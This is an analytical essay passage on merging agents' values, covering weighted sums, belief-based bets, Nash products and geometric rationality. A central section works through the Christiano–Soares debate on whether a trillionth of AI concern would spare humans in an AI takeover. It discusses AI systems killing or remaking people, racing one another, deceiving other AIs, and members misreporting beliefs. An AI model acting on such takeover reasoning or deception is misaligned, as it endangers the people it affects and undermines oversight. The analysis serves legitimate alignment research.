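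The mathematics already determined the experiment's outcome, so the experiment adds little evidence that the rule would work with real owners. The machine learning conference NeurIPS (2018) published the referees' reports with the paper. One referee objected that the method is planning with known models, not reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Another doubted that owners could state their beliefs precisely enough, and thought people often prefer a fair arrangement to a Pareto-optimal one that favors somebody else.

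### Traders who forecast badly

Markets can shift resources in the same way without a merger. If traders can bet in advance on every event that might affect them, competitive trade leads to a Pareto-optimal division. The condition for such a division is Borch's rule with Critch's factor added, which means that in each event, weight times believed probability times marginal utility is the same for everyone who receives something. Alvaro Sandroni in 2000, and Lawrence Blume and David Easley in 2006, found that under certain conditions such markets take resources away from people with inaccurate beliefs.

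Suppose the light is green or red with equal probability, the major value assigns green a 90 percent chance, and the minor value assigns it 60 percent. One green and one red flash have a joint probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 under the minor value's beliefs and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 under the major value's. Each such pair multiplies the minor value's weight relative to the major value's by about 2.7, so a minor value that starts at one millionth catches up after about 28 flashes. The minor value's estimate is also wrong, though less so, and a third trader who gives green its true probability of 50 percent would gain on it by about 4 percent per pair and eventually hold almost everything.

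The economists measure how far beliefs are from the truth by relative entropy, the average rate at which a forecaster's weight shrinks compared with that of someone who knows the true probabilities. In the long run, the share of any trader with a larger relative entropy than another's falls toward zero. This requires several conditions:

- Traders can bet on every event. If they can't, people with mistaken beliefs can survive and even drive out accurate forecasters, for example because they overestimate the return on an asset and so save more.
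- Traders are equally patient. Suppose one trader values next period's utility at 99 percent of this period's and thinks green has a 60 percent chance. Another values it at 95 percent and knows the true chance is 50 percent. The first trader's relative weight grows by about 2 percent per period on average, despite the worse forecasts.
- Total resources stay within fixed limits, neither growing forever nor shrinking toward zero. In a growing economy, differences in curvature shift the shares too, as they do for a merged agent with fixed weights.
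- Marginal utility becomes infinite as a trader's resources approach zero, which rules out linear traders.

When these conditions hold, the traders' attitudes to risk don't affect who survives, but they do affect how quickly the others' shares shrink. With logarithmic utility, doubling the minor value's weight relative to the major value's also doubles its relative resources. With a curvature of 2, it raises that ratio of resources by only about 41 percent.

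### Regret, misreporting and shared beliefs

A member that loses the bet may regret it. Alice and Bob each expected 27 from betting on the cake's color, but if red and green were equally likely, each would get 15 on average, less than the 20 from splitting the cake. Gilboa and colleagues would say that their agreement gives an outside observer no reason to approve of the bet. This seems a good objection to using Critch's rule for a society. It has less force when two parties use the rule to negotiate for themselves, because the observer would have to replace their beliefs with a third opinion that neither holds.

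Critch and Russell point out that the bet makes a contract more attractive only if the parties uphold the contract after one of them has lost. Dai's method of joint construction would help enforce it, since both sides hand over their resources before any evidence comes in. But, as Critch and Russell acknowledge, human owners usually go on living in the world where their machine acts, and may still have some control over it.

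Members may also misreport their beliefs. The rule doesn't always prevent this, although one of the NeurIPS referees thought it discourages misreporting because a member gains weight by describing the world accurately. Suppose the light flashes 30 times, both members have linear values, and the minor member's weight starts at a millionth. The major member still expects a fair coin. The minor member is 99 percent sure that all the flashes will be green, and thinks that otherwise exactly one will be red, with each day equally likely. If it reports this honestly, it wins the budget only if all 30 flashes are green. If it instead reports a 97 percent chance of all green and a 0.1 percent chance for each of the 30 sequences with one red flash, it wins in all 31 cases. Critch lists the incentive to misreport among the problems that his rule leaves open.

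If the members had the same beliefs, they would have nothing to bet on. P(o | a) and Q(o | a) would always be equal, so the factor would cancel and the rule would reduce to Harsanyi's fixed weights. Disagreement may also be harder to sustain than the examples suggest. If Alice knows that Bob has seen evidence that she hasn't, his confidence in green should change her mind. She might do better to trade him some of her weight for his information than to bet against him. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start from the same prior probabilities, and each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows, and so on, their estimates must be equal. Critch's effect therefore requires people who have different priors or who reason imperfectly.

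Two values inside one mind usually rely on the same beliefs about the world. When they do, evidence doesn't change their relative weights, however well or badly the mind predicts.

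## Would a trillionth of concern for humans be enough?

A powerful AI might mostly want something unconnected with people but also care about them very slightly. Because this concern is a value inside one mind, evidence usually doesn't change its weight, so the concern the AI starts with has to be enough. In 2023 the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Nate Soares argued about whether an AI would have such a concern and whether that concern would keep anyone alive.

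Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. He had published an essay arguing that broad, inclusive values are part of humanity's particular inheritance and that AIs would not acquire them automatically. Christiano did not dispute this, but in the comments he argued against a stronger claim he saw behind the essay, that an AI would care so little about humans that it would simply use them for their atoms.

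### Christiano's case

Christiano used "kindness" narrowly, to mean caring whether the weak agents that happen to exist get what they want. Soares called this "pseudokindness", since the ordinary word suggests much more. Christiano argued that humans have some of it and would collectively spend far more than a millionth of their resources on protecting the preferences of weak agents, although cows get only a small part of that. People kill cows because it serves some other goal, and they would not do it for an arbitrarily small gain.

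Christiano thought Soares and his MIRI colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky were about 90 percent sure that an AI's kindness would fall below a trillionth, a million times less than the human figure. He saw no good reason for such confidence. A mind with many loosely connected preferences has many chances for at least a trillionth of them to be kind. Evolution and training do little to remove so small a concern, because acting on it takes almost no resources. Developers also train AIs to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and AIs do well in training by treating people kindly.

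However, humans are only one example, and we may be generalizing from a trait we noticed because we have it. A species that loves art could conclude in the same way that all minds love art. Christiano replied that this objection doesn't apply to kindness. Every species that builds a powerful AI has reason to ask whether the AI will be kind, so we didn't pick the question because of a trait we happen to have.

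Yudkowsky had listed about ten accidents that made people kind, including the need to trade favors and the habit of understanding others through empathy. By Christiano's account, he concluded that aliens might have a 5 percent chance of being nice and AIs almost none. Christiano thought a long list made humans less likely to be an extreme case, because if kindness is the sum of ten independent factors of similar size, it varies about a third as much, relative to its average, as a single factor does. He did find one counterargument compelling. Evolution shaped people while they were not very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter, so if kindness were a significant handicap in training, enough training would eliminate it.

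Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent. In comments on Soares's earlier essay *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), he wrote that he could see the chance of an AI caring at all going down to 50 percent, but not to 10. The two estimates are separate, because he thought AIs were more likely to kill people for reasons other than indifference. AIs at war with one another might not be able to risk a delay, weak AIs might kill many people while seizing power, and an AI might have strong preferences that conflict with human survival.

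### Three measures of a trillionth

Christiano described the amount of kindness in an AI in three ways. It could be the share of its resources that the AI would spend on helping weak agents, or the weight of concern for them among its preferences. If the AI resembles an economy of many subagents, it could also be the fraction of them that are kind, or that were kind before they bargained.

Suppose an AI consists of a trillion subagents with equal weights, one of which cares only about humans while the rest care only about paperclips. If their utilities are logarithmic, the fraction of subagents that care about humans, the weight of that concern and the share of resources that goes to humans are all 10⁻¹².

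With linear utilities, the humans get nothing, although the fraction and the weight are still a trillionth. Having the trillion subagents all want different things would hardly help, because the whole budget would go to whichever cause had the highest returns, which is very unlikely to be the humans. To help the humans, the kind subagent would have to keep its own resources instead of merging.

The share depends on the shape of the utility functions. A weight of one trillionth gets humans a millionth of the budget if both utilities have a curvature of 2, but only 10⁻²⁴ of it if both are square roots.

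Christiano concludes that people live, so his argument has to be about the first measure, actual resources. His evidence about humans fits this measure, because it concerns what people would spend. His argument about messy preferences, however, concerns how many of an AI's preferences are kind. To reach a conclusion about resources from it, he needs one of three assumptions: that the utilities flatten at least as fast as logarithms, that the kind part of the AI keeps control of its share, or that people need so little that even a tiny weight secures enough. The last seems the easiest to defend, since the people now alive can live well on a finite amount.

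### What it costs to spare the Earth

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky imagined AIs that enclose the Sun in a shell of solar collectors, known as a Dyson sphere, and calculated what they would lose by leaving a hole to let sunlight reach the Earth.

The Earth blocks a disc of sunlight with area πr², where r is its radius. At the Earth's distance d, the Sun's light has spread over a sphere with area 4πd², so the Earth blocks r²/(4d²) of it. With a radius of 6.4 million meters and a distance of 150 billion meters, this is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which agrees with Yudkowsky's figure.

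Suppose the AI's main goal is linear in energy and its concern for humans is satiable, fully satisfied by the amount s of sunlight that reaches the Earth. If both utilities run from 0 to 1, the humans get their sunlight when w/W is above s/R, as in the earlier examples with a satiable minor value. If the budget R is the output of one star, the threshold is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. A weight of one trillionth is about 450 times too small, so the Earth freezes. A weight of one millionth is about 2,200 times the threshold.

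If the budget is 10¹¹ stars like the Sun, roughly a galaxy's worth, the threshold falls to 4.5 × 10⁻²¹, and a trillionth is 220 million times that. One reader made a similar correction on LessWrong, where Yudkowsky's essay appeared as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*. The reader pointed out that the AI would also have the rest of the reachable universe, which makes Earth's sunlight about 10²⁰ times smaller as a share of its resources.

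This correction depends on how the two goals are scaled. Suppose the main goal gains 1 for each star's worth of energy, while the concern for humans still runs from 0 to 1. Sparing the Earth then lowers the main goal's score by 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, whether the AI owns one star or 10¹¹. The threshold fell in the previous paragraph only because the 0-to-1 rule made each star count for a hundred-billionth as much as before. Keeping the weight at a trillionth while making that change makes the AI care 10¹¹ times as much about humans, relative to a star.

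The table shows the smallest weight ratio that spares people under each scale. The first row is for an AI that supplies only the energy human bodies use. Yudkowsky puts this at 100 watts per person, or 800 gigawatts in all.

| What the AI gives up | One star, main goal from 0 to 1 | 10¹¹ stars, main goal from 0 to 1 | Any number of stars, main goal gains 1 per star |
|---|---|---|---|
| The energy that 8 billion bodies use | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻²⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
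| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10⁻²¹ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

"A trillionth of concern" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that an AI would give up at most a trillionth of one star to spare the Earth's sunlight, in which case it will never spare it, however many stars it acquires. It could also mean that the AI would give up a trillionth of all its stars. With 10¹¹ stars, that is a tenth of a star, far more than sparing the sunlight requires. Christiano's comparison with human spending suggests the second reading, since he speaks of a fraction of everything the agent has. But evidence that an AI has some fragments of kindness doesn't show which of these preferences it has. If its main goal were logarithmic, the threshold would fall as the budget grew, even without any rescaling, so the shape of an AI's preferences at very large scales also matters.

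People might also want more than the energy their bodies use. One reader of *On eating the Sun*, a LessWrong post about dismantling the Sun, thinks the vast majority would probably want to live on Earth in their physical bodies, and that many would want children. In that case the lower row of the table applies, and a growing population might eventually need more than that.

Christiano thought that an AI that kept humans alive would lose mainly time rather than sunlight. An AI that built its industry as fast as possible would wreck the Earth's climate long before it finished a Dyson sphere. He guessed that keeping the planet livable would slow the AI down by about a month, and that killing humans would gain it between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources.

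How long an AI would wait for humans' sake depends on how much it loses by waiting. Suppose it loses a ten-billionth of its eventual resources per year, as it might if distant galaxies slowly moved out of reach. It then loses about 8 × 10⁻¹² of them in a month, so a trillionth of concern would justify waiting less than four days, and a billionth would justify waiting about ten years. This fits Christiano's remark that at a billionth the humans wouldn't have to die, whereas at a trillionth it matters whether an AI could store people's brain states and revive them later. An AI that discounted the future by 5 percent a year would need to care much more, because it would lose 0.4 percent of everything it valued by waiting a month.

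### Billionaires who don't care

In his essay, Yudkowsky argued against the view that superintelligent AIs will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is large. He compared the Earth's share of sunlight to $77 of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, who could easily afford to send you $77 but won't.

In terms of weights, this is the case where w is zero, which doesn't exceed the threshold however low it is. Yudkowsky later explained that he meant nothing broader, and that Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to, but whether he did would depend almost entirely on his wanting to. If Arnault spent $77 at a time on random things, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them, far fewer than the number of possible things.

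Several readers thought the example worked against him. One put Arnault's gifts to charity at around $100 million, which is about 0.06 percent of $170 billion and over a million times the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. Another compared humanity to the founder of a company that earns $77 a year. Arnault takes it over, expands it until it earns $170 billion a year, and the founder asks to keep the $77 as a pension. Most people would expect him to agree. A defender of the essay answered that Arnault gives to causes he chooses, such as rebuilding Notre-Dame, and that nothing makes humans special among all the things an AI could support. But humans already exist, so the AI has to decide what happens to them, which it doesn't have to do for most possible projects. This makes the AI more likely to support humans than a random cause, though it doesn't mean that the AI would want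 what they want.

Humans also can't count on buying the sunlight. Economists have known since David Ricardo that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but the weaker side may still not earn enough to live on. When cars replaced horses, some horses' work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. To keep the sunlight by trading, humans would have to produce more with it, by the AI's standards, than the AI could.

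Yudkowsky also doubted that AIs would take a few gigawatts and stop. An AI that is content with modest results could still build a successor that isn't, because the successor would secure the modest results too. And if training produces a utility function with a hundred pieces, a little more energy can probably always increase one of them. That seems plausible, but an insatiable piece doesn't keep resources from a satiable concern for humans whose weight is above the threshold. A hundred pieces also give an AI a hundred chances for one of them to be kindness, which was Christiano's point.

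The essay refutes the argument from the size of the solar system, but not Christiano's claim that the weight is probably above zero. The objections about the size of the weight are less developed. Soares wrote that getting a highly capable AI to care even a tiny bit after reflection is almost as hard as the whole problem of aligning it with human values. A reader of the 2023 exchange thought it about 90 percent likely that the AIs humans build soon will have no kindness at all, because a system can understand kindness perfectly without valuing it. Another worried that competition among AIs would gradually eliminate any small concern. That pressure seems weak when the concern takes a trillionth of an AI's resources, since the AI falls behind by only a trillionth in each round. It becomes serious if sparing people delays an AI by a few days at the start, when those days may decide which AI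 wins.

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call the survival scenarios niche and write that it is "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. But one participant in the 2023 discussions, who had estimated a 50 percent chance that a misaligned AI takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people, later added that he now considered mass death notably less likely.

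### The wrong kind of concern

Soares agreed with Christiano that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents in precisely the right way, there was a decent chance that people alive today would have an enjoyable future. But he doubted that an AI would help them in the right way.

"Satisfying the preferences" of humans could mean giving them what they ask for, what their past choices suggest they want, or what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer. An AI that granted wishes might leave only the most careful people alive and well. Soares asked what such an AI would do with a baby, and whether it would let the baby grow up. He thought an AI could work out what humans mean by helping them, but would probably end up caring about them in a different way, because there are so many possible ways to care.

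Soares also doubted that humans have the trait Christiano ascribed to them. He said he might pay five dollars to have the preferences of all fish satisfied, but not if the same five dollars could satisfy them in a way that also taught the fish the meaning of friendship. He guessed that if humans met a young alien civilization, they would teach it friendship rather than grant its desires.

Suppose the minor value assigns 1 to humans living as they choose and 1.1 to humans remade into something the AI finds more appealing, with both options using the same resources. The AI then remakes them. Increasing the weight a millionfold doesn't change this, because it multiplies both numbers.

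Christiano replied that ordinary people don't help others this way. If the creatures they are trying to help hate the help, they try something else. He conceded that some utilitarians might, without reflection, help humans in a way that most humans would find as bad as murder, but he considered this unusual. He thought that respecting someone's preferences usually involves respecting their autonomy, and that an AI didn't have to work out humanity's ideal preferences to avoid killing everyone. Soares answered that the creatures might endorse every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the outset, much as teenagers with bad philosophies might commit to them permanently if they had the power. Another participant suggested that an AI worried about doing harm could leave people alone.

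This last suggestion seems hard to dismiss as too difficult, since leaving people alone requires little philosophy. But it works only if the AI cares about people having their own way, and not about something that people merely resemble.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that an AI's concern for humans would survive reflection, even if it were the right kind of concern. He compared it to the concern people once had for gods and spirits. Modern people stopped believing that "gods" was a useful category, and they don't feel that they betrayed anything. A superintelligent AI might come to think the same of "existing weak agents", or decide that some idealized human was a better object for its kindness than the actual ones. Christiano replied that this amounted to predicting that humans, too, would give up nearly all their kindness to existing beings if they thought for long enough,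 which he did not believe. Another commenter argued that an AI with some kindness would steer its own reflection away from results that horrified it. Habryka agreed that the AI wouldn't be horrified by the results, but thought that he would be.

### Competing for the same people

A concern of the right kind can also lose to another of the AI's preferences, so a positive weight does not guarantee that the concern gets any resources. Soares pointed out that an AI can easily avoid spending even a trillionth of its resources on something if a nearby alternative is even better.

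Suppose that, besides its main goal, an AI has two minor values. One, with a weight of one trillionth, is that people live as they choose. The other, with a weight of ten trillionths, is that the same people be remade. If the AI has 10¹¹ stars and each utility runs from 0 to 1, either project lowers the main goal's utility by 4.5 × 10⁻²¹, and both weights are far above the threshold. But the AI can't do both to the same people, so it acts on the larger weight and remakes them. More stars wouldn't change this, because the conflict is over the people, not energy.

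The AI could copy everyone, remake one set and leave the other alone. Soares expected this reply and was skeptical of it. Copying everyone would satisfy the first value only if that value didn't object to what happened to the copies.

Another participant asked why an AI with a trillionth of kindness couldn't also have a trillionth of other human-like preferences, such as enjoying the suffering of its enemies or exercising arbitrary power. This may be the strongest objection to Christiano's conclusion, because it uses his own premise. If a mind with many fragments of preference probably has a kind one, it probably also has others that concern people, and some may carry more weight. Christiano replied that he had argued only against the claim that AIs would be indifferent, and that his 50 percent already included AIs whose preferences were incompatible with human survival. He also thought that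 training was much less likely than evolution to produce spite, since an AI gains nothing from spite during training. The other participant answered that spite could arise when developers train many AIs against one another or try to teach an AI a sense of justice.

Human treatment of animals gives some support to both sides. People protect some animals at considerable expense and spend far more on eating others. In a 2024 discussion of the exchange, one reader concluded that we can infer little from a millionth of kindness unless we know the rest of the utility function doesn't outweigh it. But farm animals are useful to people in a way that humans may not be to a superintelligent AI. If nothing else in the AI's preferences concerned humans, a weight above the threshold would be enough.

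Soares moved partway toward Christiano during the exchange. He wrote that the conversation was making him think it somewhat more likely that an AI with badly aimed values would keep existing humans and alter them to suit its preferences, instead of killing them. He thought Christiano's argument plausibly raised the chance of this to at least 1 in 1,000, and said he wasn't sure where he would end up.

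## Proposals that give up the fixed weighted sum

In all these cases, a value with a positive weight can get no resources because the agent maximizes a sum with fixed weights. Some researchers conclude that agents should not merge this way. They suggest that the members keep some power after the merger, or that the merged agent multiply the members' utilities instead of adding them.

### Ngo's cake

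In March 2025 the AI researcher Richard Ngo sketched what he called a scale-free theory of agency, which would describe a person's conflicting drives, a whole person, a company and a country in the same terms. He argues against the weighted sum with an example in which Alice and Bob, who each have linear utility in cake, merge into one expected-utility maximizer. Whoever has the larger weight gets all the cake. If the weights are equal, the merged agent doesn't care who gets the cake, so a tiny incentive can make it give all of it to either of them.

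This is the familiar corner solution for linear values, but Ngo drew a broader lesson from it. Alice and Bob might want their merged agent to care about fairness between them, and a weighted average of their two utilities can't include a new value. They could toss a coin before merging to decide whose goal the agent adopts. But then the pair, like the paperclip and staple AIs, isn't acting as an expected-utility maximizer, and whoever loses the toss has a strong reason to renege. Ngo thought this danger was greatest when the members can't foresee every decision the merged agent will face, which is nearly always the case.

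Several readers defended the weighted sum. One thought that Ngo hadn't taken linear utility seriously. If Alice's utility is linear, she likes an even chance of two cakes as much as one certain cake, and she prefers the gamble if it comes with an extra crumb. So she and Bob should build an agent that weights them equally and gives everything to whichever of them it can serve with fewer resources. Another reader pointed out that two agents would never settle for a merger off the Pareto frontier, because another merger would be better for both. He expected the frontier to curve for agents whose preferences are more complicated than linear utility in cake, so that they could merge without a coin flip.

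Ngo agreed with the point about linear utility, but thought that the arrangement falls apart once the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. He gave three reasons:

- Alice and Bob have an incentive to lie about how hard they are to serve. (Ngo wrote that each would overstate the difficulty. If the cake goes to whoever is cheaper, though, the lie that pays is to understate it.)
- Once one of them realizes that no more cake is coming, that person wants to leave.
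- Outsiders can exploit the merged agent. Suppose it has $100 and a cake costs $1 whoever eats it. If a friend of Alice's offers cakes at 99 cents on condition that Alice eats them, the agent buys all its cakes from the friend, and Bob's half of the money feeds Alice.

He answered the point about the frontier by comparing a merger to a marriage. If husband and wife each make some of the decisions, some of their choices will clash, and the couple will fall short of the frontier. They could reach it if one of them made every decision and gave full weight to the other's wishes. But few people would hand over that much power, because a dictator has little reason to go on caring about the other's wishes. Countries accept the inefficiency of democratic competition for the same reason.

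Dai, who had proposed that AIs merge by jointly building a successor, thought lying might be a less serious problem than Ngo supposed, because a superintelligent AI could probably work out another AI's real goals from its history. Ngo doubted this, since more intelligent AIs would be better at deceiving as well as at detecting deception.

Most of Ngo's objections concern trust, and they apply to many other arrangements too. If Alice and Bob can verify each other's goals and make binding commitments, a coin toss before the merger gives them the fairness they want. The objection about unforeseen cases is more fundamental, because the members can't verify a plan for a situation that none of them has imagined.

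### Agreeing on a procedure

Ngo's alternative, which he called coalitional agency, is for the members to agree on a way of making decisions instead of a utility function. He wanted the procedure to be incentive-compatible, meaning that each member does best by following it honestly. In the classic example, Alice cuts a cake and Bob chooses a piece. Alice cuts as evenly as she can because Bob will take the larger piece, and neither has to reveal a utility function. Members could also each take charge of one type of decision, vote between two options, or let a randomly chosen member decide.

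Ngo imagined a whole mind that combines three institutions. Its parts would trade on a prediction market to settle what the mind believes, bid in an auction for the right to carry out a plan and collect its reward, and vote on what the mind values. He borrowed the idea for the vote from the philosophers Toby Newberry and Toby Ord, who model a person unsure between moral theories as a parliament. The parliament draws one ballot at random, so each voter's favorite option wins with a probability equal to that voter's share of the votes.

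If one ballot is drawn at random to decide each question, a minor value with a millionth of the votes has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding each one. It can also trade that chance for a small guaranteed share of the budget, which is better for both values than the draw if both have square-root utility. The weakness of the scheme, as Ngo noted, is that voters who expect to bargain benefit from starting at extreme positions.

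Ngo described all this as vague and tentative. One problem is that a procedure may have no beliefs or goals of its own, which makes its behavior hard to predict. Using a procedure also doesn't by itself settle how much a weak member receives. If Alice brought nearly all of the cake, she would refuse to cut and choose, because that gives Bob half. The members still have to bargain over which procedure to adopt, and Ngo suggested using standard bargaining theory for that.

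### Multiplying instead of adding

The best-known solution in bargaining theory, which Nash proposed in 1950, is to choose the option that maximizes the product of the members' gains. A member's gain is its expected utility minus what it would get without an agreement. This rule picked the even split when two agents divided a dollar. To give members unequal influence, we raise each gain to a power equal to that member's weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The 2025 essay *unpacking geometric rationality* compares this to voting in a company, where the gain of a shareholder with three votes would appear in the product three times.

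Suppose the minor value has a weight of a, and both values have linear utility and would get nothing without an agreement. If the minor value receives a fraction x of the budget, the merged agent maximizes

xᵃ × (1 − x)¹⁻ᵃ.

Taking the logarithm doesn't change which x is best, so we can maximize

a × ln x + (1 − a) × ln(1 − x)

instead. The slope of this expression is a/x − (1 − a)/(1 − x). It is positive when x is small, reaches zero when a × (1 − x) = (1 − a) × x, which means x = a, and is negative after that. The minor value's share therefore equals its weight.

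The weighted sum, by contrast, gives the minor value nothing whenever its weight a is below one half. So a linear value with a weight of one millionth gets a millionth of the budget if the agent maximizes the weighted product, but nothing if it maximizes the weighted sum.

The expression with logarithms resembles the one for two values with logarithmic utility, which also receive shares equal to their weights, but it applies the logarithm to each member's expected utility, not its resources. A one-in-a-million chance of the whole budget therefore scores exactly as well as a certain millionth. A member with logarithmic utility would reject that gamble, because ending up with nothing would be infinitely bad.

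The table compares the two rules for a budget of 100 million units. Each utility runs from 0 for nothing to 1 for the whole budget, and nobody gets anything without an agreement.

| Values | Minor value's weight | Weighted sum | Weighted product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both linear | One millionth | Nothing | A millionth of the budget |
| Both square-root | One millionth | A trillionth of the budget | A millionth of the budget |
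| Major linear, minor satisfied by 5 units | One millionth | All 5 units | All 5 units |
| Major linear, minor satisfied by 5 units | One hundred-millionth | Nothing | 1 unit |
| Each needs 60 percent of the budget or gets no utility | One millionth | Nothing | A one-in-a-million chance of success |

The two rules hardly differ for a satiable minor value whose weight is above the threshold. Below the threshold, the sum gives the value nothing, while the product gives it a fraction *a* of the budget. In the last row, a lottery gives a higher product, because if the major value wins with certainty, the minor value's utility is zero, and so is the product.

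Multiplying also removes the problem of scales. If we measure the minor value's utility on a scale a thousand times finer, the product for every option grows by the same factor, 1,000 to the power a, so no choice changes. A weight of one millionth therefore has the same effect on any scale.

Scott Garrabrant's *Geometric Rationality* (2022) builds a broader theory around this kind of average. It groups together techniques that tend to maximize the geometric expectation of things like money, which is the same as maximizing the expected logarithm. To calculate a geometric expectation, we raise each possible amount to the power of its probability and multiply the results. Besides Nash bargaining, the techniques include Kelly betting, in which a gambler stakes the fraction of her money that maximizes the expected logarithm of her wealth. For a group, Garrabrant imagines someone who doesn't know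 which member she will be, and treats the members' weights as her probabilities of being each one. She calculates each member's expected utility in the ordinary way, then takes the geometric average across the members.

### Weights that appear afterward

The outcome that maximizes the product also maximizes a weighted sum. Suppose this outcome gives the minor value a utility of u and the major value a utility of U. A small change in u raises the logarithm of the product by a/u times the change, and a small change in U raises it by (1 − a)/U times the change. The sum with weights w = a/u and W = (1 − a)/U therefore ranks small changes the same way. Because the agent can use lotteries, the set of achievable utility pairs is convex, so an outcome that no small change can improve under this sum maximizes the sum.

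For example, suppose both values have square-root utility, with a budget of 100 and a = 0.2. Maximizing the product gives the minor value 20 units, so the utilities are 4.47 and 8.94 and the weights come to 0.045 and 0.089. The weight ratio is one half, and a weighted sum with that ratio also gives the minor value 20 units, as in an earlier example. Someone who saw only the result could describe the agent as maximizing that sum, but we needed the result to calculate the weights.

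The product and the fixed sum differ when circumstances change. If both values are linear, the weights are equal for any a, so the sum is the same however the budget is divided. Suppose each unit then becomes 1 percent more useful to the major value. With a = 0.01, maximizing the product still gives the minor value 1 unit out of 100, but maximizing the sum with the same equal weights gives it nothing.

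### Where zero lies

Multiplying makes the size of the unit irrelevant, but the choice of zero still matters. In a negotiation, zero is what each side gets if the talks fail. Suppose two agents with linear goals would be left with 1 unit and 79 units after a fight, but would have 100 units between them if they merged. The weight divides only the 20 units that merging saves, so the minor value gets 1.2 units with a = 0.01 and 11 units with a = 0.5.

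Negotiators also have to exclude any option that leaves someone worse off than no agreement, because two losses multiply to a positive number. *unpacking geometric rationality* adds that with three or more members it is not obvious what "no agreement" means, since some of them may form a faction without the rest. Garrabrant's approach works best for quantities that cannot fall below zero, such as dollars or coconuts. The essay describes this limit as awkward because people can lose some of the dollars they have.

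Competing values in one mind have no talks that could fail. If zero means receiving nothing, any positive weight secures something, so even a trillionth of concern for humans would stop an AI from leaving them with nothing. But suppose the minor value's zero is again the outcome in which the agent destroys what that value cares about, so that receiving nothing scores 0.9. Its utility is then 0.9 + 0.1 × x, and the agent maximizes

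a × ln(0.9 + 0.1 × x) + (1 − a) × ln(1 − x).

At x = 0 the slope is a/9 − (1 − a), which is positive only when a is above 0.9, so a linear minor value gets nothing unless it has more than 90 percent of the weight. There is also no particular reason to expect a single mind to multiply its values, and Harsanyi's theorem gives a coherent mind a reason to add them.

### Paying for a coin toss

By that theorem, an agent that respects its members' unanimous preferences but does not add their utilities must break one of the conditions of coherence. The weighted product breaks independence. *On The Independence Axiom* treats the other three conditions as relatively uncontroversial and independence as the one that imposes most of the structure on preferences. According to *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, the usual objection to independence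 is that it conflicts with preferences that seem rational, such as Allais's and those Daniel Ellsberg described, in which people favor bets whose odds they know. The weighted product adds another objection, based on fairness between members.

To see the cost, suppose that two members have equal weights and the merged agent has two options:

- Option A gives Alice a utility of 1 and Bob 0.2.
- Option B gives Alice 0.2 and Bob 1.

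The product is 0.2 for either option. If a fair coin decides, each member expects 0.6 and the product is 0.36. Now suppose the toss reduces whatever each member receives by a fifth. Each then expects 0.48 and the product is about 0.23, so the agent still tosses the coin. If the coin picks option A, Alice ends up with 0.8 and Bob with 0.16. Both would have been better off if the agent had chosen option A without the toss. The same is true if the coin picks option B.

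Bob still has reason to want the toss, because he expects 0.48 from it and would get only 0.2 from option A alone. Diamond's second patient wants the coin for the same reason. Alice would likewise prefer the toss to option B alone.

Once the coin has landed, with 0.8 for Alice and 0.16 for Bob, the product is 0.128. Another toss on the same terms would give each an expected 0.384, for a product of about 0.147, so the agent accepts the loss and tosses again. After ten tosses, whichever option is chosen gives Alice and Bob about 11 percent of what it would have given them at the start. Decision theorists call this a money pump, and they usually defend the axioms by arguing that an agent that violates them is vulnerable to one.

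### Keeping to an earlier agreement

The merged agent can avoid the pump by comparing whole plans at the start. A plan to toss once scores 0.23 and a plan to toss twice scores 0.147, so the agent should plan to toss once. If it follows this plan, it turns down the second toss.

Garrabrant relies on this defense in an example about a married couple. Alice would rather live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston. Bob may also get a job in California, which he would like much more than either city, while Alice likes California about as much as Boston. These utilities fit the story:

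| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Boston | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| California | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |

If California were not an option, the couple would choose Boston. But suppose Bob has an 80 percent chance of the job. A plan to fall back on Boston gives Alice 0.4 and Bob 0.9, a product of 0.36. A plan to fall back on Atlanta gives Alice 0.44 and Bob 0.84, a product of 0.37. The couple choose Atlanta as the fallback because Bob already expects so much from California. The chance of California has reversed their preference between the other two cities, which violates independence.

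Another agent could try to make money from this. The couple have reserved a house in Boston in case the job falls through, and they pay a small fee to change the reservation to Atlanta. Then the job falls through. If they compare the two cities again from scratch, they pay a second fee to return to the house they started with. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse the second change because they are content with the plan they made. *Unpacking geometric rationality* explains that the agent has to keep track of which plan it is carrying out, instead of treating each decision in isolation.

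This seems a good defense when the couple actually made the plan. The plan's product corresponds to a weighted sum in which Alice's weight is 0.84/0.44, or about 1.9 times Bob's. With those weights, Atlanta scores 1.35 and Boston 1.26, so a couple who fix the weights when they make the plan will go to Atlanta even if they don't feel committed to the plan. They violate independence only when choosing the plan and satisfy it from then on, so the product is mainly a way to choose weights, and to choose lotteries where the frontier is flat.

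An agent that recomputes the product after every piece of news can also lose resources without meeting a clever opponent. In the earlier case, two linear agents merge with equal weights before they know whose goal will yield more per unit of resource. If the merged agent maximizes the product in advance, it plans to give everything to whichever goal turns out to yield more. If it waits for the news, it splits the resources evenly, and each agent expects less from the merger.

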